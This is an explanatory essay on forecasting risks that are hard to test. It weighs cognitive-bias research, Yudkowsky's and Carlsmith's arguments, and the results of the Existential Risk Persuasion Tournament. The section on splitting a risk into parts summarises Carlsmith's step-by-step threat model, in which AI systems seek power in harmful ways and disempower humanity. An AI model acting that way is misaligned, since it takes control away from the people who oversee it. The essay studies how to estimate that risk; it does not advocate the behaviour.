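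Kahneman was more hopeful about organisations than about individuals, because organisations work more slowly and can make people follow a procedure. The tournament results partly support him, since teams improved more than individuals who had only taken the training. But they also suggest that he was a little too pessimistic about individuals, who improved after 45 minutes of instruction. The instruction taught them steps to take, such as finding a comparison class, as well as errors to watch for. An organisation can build the same step into its forms by asking for the record of similar projects before anyone writes down an estimate. Fox would then have had to give his figures at the start, whether or not he noticed that he was being too optimistic.

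## Whether the framework can guide judgement of risks that cannot be tested

A risk is hard to test when it has few or no past cases and nobody can score forecasts in time to learn from them. Seymour Fox knew how long other textbook teams had taken, but nobody has comparable figures for human extinction or for the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist yet. People who judge such risks have to rely heavily on argument and intuition.

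Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired intuition much more than Kahneman did, worked out together when it deserves trust. Klein had studied experienced fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein write that they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time. They concluded that skilled intuition requires a situation with cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

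Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the conditions, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of the task, because large historical events depend on too many accidents. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

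An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People feel confident when their evidence fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. They may also carry confidence over from tasks they do well. An intelligence analyst who gets regular feedback on short-range judgements about a conflict may feel just as sure about where it will stand in 30 years.

The usual replacement for weak intuition is a statistical formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in eight. But a formula needs similar past cases and a measurable outcome, and hard-to-test risks lack these too. Some risks can still be calculated when Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition aren't met. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and craters without relying on intuition.

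### Yudkowsky's list against the replication record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, applied the research on biases to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), written before the large replication projects, he assured readers that experimenters had already tested the obvious objections and found the results robust. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about existential risks, so every application in the chapter is an extrapolation.

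| Bias | State of the evidence | Likely effect on a hard-to-test risk |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Letter task doubtful; errors about causes of death better supported | Could raise or lower the estimate |
| Hindsight | Holds | Makes the future seem more predictable |
| Conjunction | Holds for Linda when people see one description at a time | Raises estimates for detailed stories, whether of disaster or of safety |
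| Anchoring | Very strong for a number in the question; failed for an incidental one | Pulls the estimate towards the number supplied |
| Affect | Main experiment replicated | Lowers the perceived risk of things people like |
| Scope neglect | Common in surveys, but its size depends on the survey | Affects how much people care, not how likely the event is |
| Overconfidence | Too-narrow ranges well supported | Makes the range too narrow without showing which way to move it |

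Yudkowsky's first evidence on availability is a version of the letter task, which is weak. His better evidence is a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things cause death. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide was a more common cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated with the coverage at 0.85 and 0.89.

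Part of this pattern arises because people with only a vague idea of the figures guess too close to the middle, which makes rare causes seem more common and common ones rarer. That doesn't explain why people ranked homicide above diabetes, for which selective reporting is a plausible reason. But the correlations don't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

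Availability is harder to apply to extinction because it can explain both underestimates and overestimates, so it can't show which mistake someone has made. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk because humanity has never experienced an extinction. He also complains that reporters cite the *Terminator* films as if they were historical cases, which should make extinction by machines very easy to imagine and therefore easy to overestimate.

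The evidence for hindsight bias is stronger. In one experiment Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Only 24% of those who knew just what the city had known thought precautions were necessary. When people also knew that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, and an instruction to avoid hindsight made no difference. People who think past disasters were easy to foresee will probably expect to foresee the next one too.

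The most relevant evidence on conjunctions comes from professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Each group saw only one description, and the Linda effect has also held up best under that condition. Yudkowsky goes too far, though, when he says the conjunction fallacy has survived every test meant to disprove it.

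He also stretches anchoring beyond the evidence. He argues that if a briefly presented number can shift an estimate, a whole film should shift it more. But incidental numbers had no effect in Many Labs 2, so this argument is weak. Another of his examples is an experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which a sign limiting shoppers to 12 cans of soup led them to buy more. Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research. The soup result may still be true, but it needs independent replication.

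The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something's risks and benefits from a single good or bad feeling about it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Telling people that the benefits were large made them rate the risks as smaller, although the information was only about benefits. Gilad Feldman's replication programme later found much the same pattern. The finding is useful for judging new technologies because people often have feelings about them before they know much. Yudkowsky says he once expected the largest benefits of all from artificial intelligence and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the subject, he still expected large benefits but was much more worried.

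Scope neglect is the failure to value a problem in proportion to its size. In a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay in extra tax to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the survey also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have treated all three as small.

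Other surveys show some sensitivity to scope, but much less than a proportional response. In one study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from chlorinated drinking water made people willing to pay only about four times as much. We can therefore reasonably expect people to care too little about the difference between ten million deaths and a hundred million. But someone who neglects scope may still have the probability right, so correcting the neglect is no reason to think the disaster more likely.

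The evidence on overconfidence is the most directly useful. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Practice with feedback reduced the misses in another group from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Experts make the same mistake. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

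### When two sound corrections disagree

Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Suppose another disaster could happen in any of ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of several alternatives will.

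Many real risks can happen by several routes, each with several steps. If each of ten routes needs five steps with a 40% chance each, any one route has a chance of about 1%, and the total is about 10%. A sceptic can cite real findings that people overrate chains of events like each of these routes, while someone more worried can cite equally real findings that people underrate the total when there are many routes. Neither finding shows how large the error is for this particular risk.

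The description of a risk also affects how people judge it. Yudkowsky points out that extinction could come from any of several causes, so a forecaster may underestimate the total risk. He also warns against detailed reassurances that depend on every safeguard in a series working. Both warnings suggest more concern, but a detailed story of how the disaster would happen deserves as much suspicion as a detailed reassurance.

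### Splitting a risk into parts

Support theory explains why the way someone divides a risk can change the total. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed it in 1994. On their account, people judge the probability of a description by how much support they can think of for it, compared with the alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. According to the theory, splitting A into named parts usually increases its support, because the names bring to mind possibilities that the general description left out. For example, if "disaster" has a support of 1 and "no disaster" has 9, the judged probability of disaster is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If three named kinds of disaster have a support of 0.6 each, the judged probability rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 9), or 17%, without any new evidence.

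Tversky and Koehler found that people gave natural causes of death a higher total probability when the question listed them separately. One group put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Natural causes accounted for more than nine in ten deaths in the United States, so the divided question produced the more accurate answer. A higher total after splitting doesn't prove exaggeration, because the list may have reminded people of real causes.

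The effect also has exceptions. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that naming unusual examples within a category could make the whole category seem less likely. So there is no standard amount to subtract from a risk estimate when its author has listed many threats.

Splitting a risk into required steps can push the estimate the other way. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk that AI systems that seek power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

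| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They go on to disempower humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

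Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same steps gave overall estimates ranging from far below 1% to more than 75%.

Yudkowsky objects that such estimates can suffer from what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who list many required steps give each one too low a probability, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. He adds that they leave out other routes to the same result. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and so put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the hurdles were clearly linked, since a candidate strong enough to clear the first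 three is more likely to clear the fourth.

Links like these can make a large difference. In the example with five steps at 80%, if success at the first step makes each later one 95% likely, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 65%, almost twice the original 33%. Carlsmith's steps already allow for such links in principle, so a critic who thinks his total is too low has to show which probability is too low and why. A sceptic has to show why the total is too high, perhaps by arguing that Carlsmith missed a step or that governments would intervene before the fifth. The list of steps is useful for finding where people disagree, even if the product of the probabilities deserves little trust.

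### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, made the largest attempt to get careful estimates of these risks. It brought together experts on existential risks and superforecasters with good records on short-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people went through four stages over four months, with rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

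In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

The debate did little to bring the groups into agreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger thinks news about AI safety at the time may also explain some of the change.

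Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they had little fear of an embarrassing score. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, since someone could honestly expect a danger that only becomes visible late.

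The tournament's format may also have discouraged agreement. Participants argued in written comments, often with people they knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to existential risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between their forecasts therefore doesn't show how experts in general differ from good forecasters.

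A follow-up project gave 22 people much more time to understand one another. Those worried about AI and those sceptical of the danger started about 25 percentage points apart in their estimates of the risk by 2100. After 50 to 100 hours each, they largely understood the other side's arguments but still disagreed. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The answer to the best question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

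But the two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when a disaster might happen, and anyone who accused either side of a general bias about AI would overlook that.

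### How the question changed the answer

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which lie between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The researchers asked the same people again, this time showing them the probabilities of some rare events. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for AI fell to one in 30 million.

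The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and picked a number from the list to match. People who think in percentages may do the same with 1% or 2%. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

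This is the form of anchoring that replicates best, where people with little idea of the answer are shown numbers directly. The new version of the question also used odds instead of percentages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format.

Experts and superforecasters may be harder to influence. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would cut the experts' 6% to about 0.008%. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on either group. Until someone runs it, the tournament's estimates are better evidence of how the groups differ when asked the same question than of the true size of the risk.

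### What the first scores show

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 research plan, called for tournaments that still hold people strictly accountable for short-term accuracy. If the forecasters who were accurate in the short term agreed about the long term, their long-term views might deserve extra weight. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported its first scores, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then. The institute summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

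Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
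| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four tests were independent, the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly, so they are much weaker evidence than that figure suggests. They also tested forecasts of what AI can do, not of whether it will cause a disaster.

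The experts' tendency to expect change made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was again larger. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

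Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which suit such rules, and a no-change rule would also be right about human extinction until extinction happened.

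Short-range accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, because it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Even if one group proves clearly more accurate on that question, it might be wrong about what such AI would do.

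### Accusing an opponent of bias

Both sides in a dispute over an untestable risk can find a bias in the other. Films may have made some people too worried, while others may be calm because they have never imagined a disaster without precedent. Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will seem to match "the pattern of at least one psychological error". He advises critics to look for factual mistakes first, because nobody can learn from psychology how often asteroids hit the Earth.

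His warning is right, though his own chapter doesn't entirely follow it. When he asks why more people aren't working on existential risks, he lists overoptimism, a lack of remembered extinctions, neglect of the stakes and several other errors, nearly all of which would make people worry too little. A reader could list as many reasons why people who study disasters for a living might worry too much.

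A charge of bias is a stronger objection to an unexplained estimate than to an argument. If someone says only that her experience suggests a 10% risk, her reliability is most of the evidence, and it is fair to ask where the number came from. If she sets out six steps with a reason for each, a critic can check the reasons, and calling her overconfident does not refute any of them.

Even a justified charge of bias usually shows less than the accuser thinks. Suppose an analyst would warn of disaster 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't. Her warning is then almost no evidence of danger, and a listener who had put the probability at 5% should raise it only to about 5.6%. Her bias is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't justify going below 5%.

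Some accusations of bias do help people return to discussing the facts. A critic who suspects a conjunction fallacy has to name the details that make the story less probable, and both sides can then discuss whether the story needs them.

### What a careful forecaster can still do

The most useful precaution is to ask the same question in more than one form. A forecaster can give an answer as a percentage and later as a frequency such as "one in 1,000", estimate the total before its parts, and estimate the chance of safety as well as the chance of disaster. If she puts the chance of disaster at 5% when asked one way and at 1 in 100,000 when asked another, she doesn't yet have a stable opinion, and anyone using her number should know that.

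Several people should also write down their estimates before they talk, so that the first speaker doesn't anchor everyone else. For very small probabilities, the method of combining the estimates can change the result a lot. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 12.6%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.6%. Reporting only one of these figures hides most of the disagreement.

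The outside view needs more than one reference class here. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. For an event that hasn't happened in a given number of periods, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates its chance in the next period as one divided by that number plus two. This gives a chance of extinction of about one in 3,000 per century. But our survival so far is weak evidence about dangers people have created recently. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years, and the same rule gives a chance of about 1.2% that someone will next year. Most nuclear attacks wouldn't cause extinction, so that figure isn't enough on its own either. Reporting both shows how much the estimate depends on whether the new dangers resemble the old ones.

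Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. This lets people raise doubts that a committed group tends to suppress. For a risk that is hard to test, the exercise may uncover a way disaster could happen that the team had missed, but a longer list of causes also tends to make disaster seem more likely.

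Forecasters should give wide ranges for the probability of a disaster, and decision-makers should check whether the best choice changes within that range. Suppose a $10 million precaution would certainly prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. It pays for itself, on average, if the chance of disaster is above one in 5,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 6% can both support the precaution without settling their dispute. Someone who puts it at one in 15 million should oppose it, so in that case it is worth arguing about the number.

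A forecaster can't correct an estimate by the size of an effect in a laboratory. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he suggests that an expert who says "a million to one" without data or a precise model is probably calibrated at more like 20 to 1, though he adds that this isn't an exact conversion. If experts dismissed 1,000 separate dangers as "a million to one", odds of 20 to 1 would imply that about 48 of them would happen. One source of such figures is an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death. When they claimed odds of at least a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. Blind guesses would be right half the time on those questions, but not on predictions about unusual catastrophes.

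Numerical corrections can work when forecasters have a record. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* gives a common formula, which turns a stated probability p into p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ). Values of γ above 1 make forecasts more extreme, and values below 1 move them towards 50%. Barbara Mellers and colleagues used it to improve combined forecasts in the geopolitical tournament, where they could check it against the outcomes of many questions. Applied to a 1% risk of extinction, the formula gives about 0.01% if γ is 2 and about 9% if γ is 0.5. Forecasters have no set of past extinctions to test these values against, so whoever picks γ is mostly putting in their own opinion of the risk.
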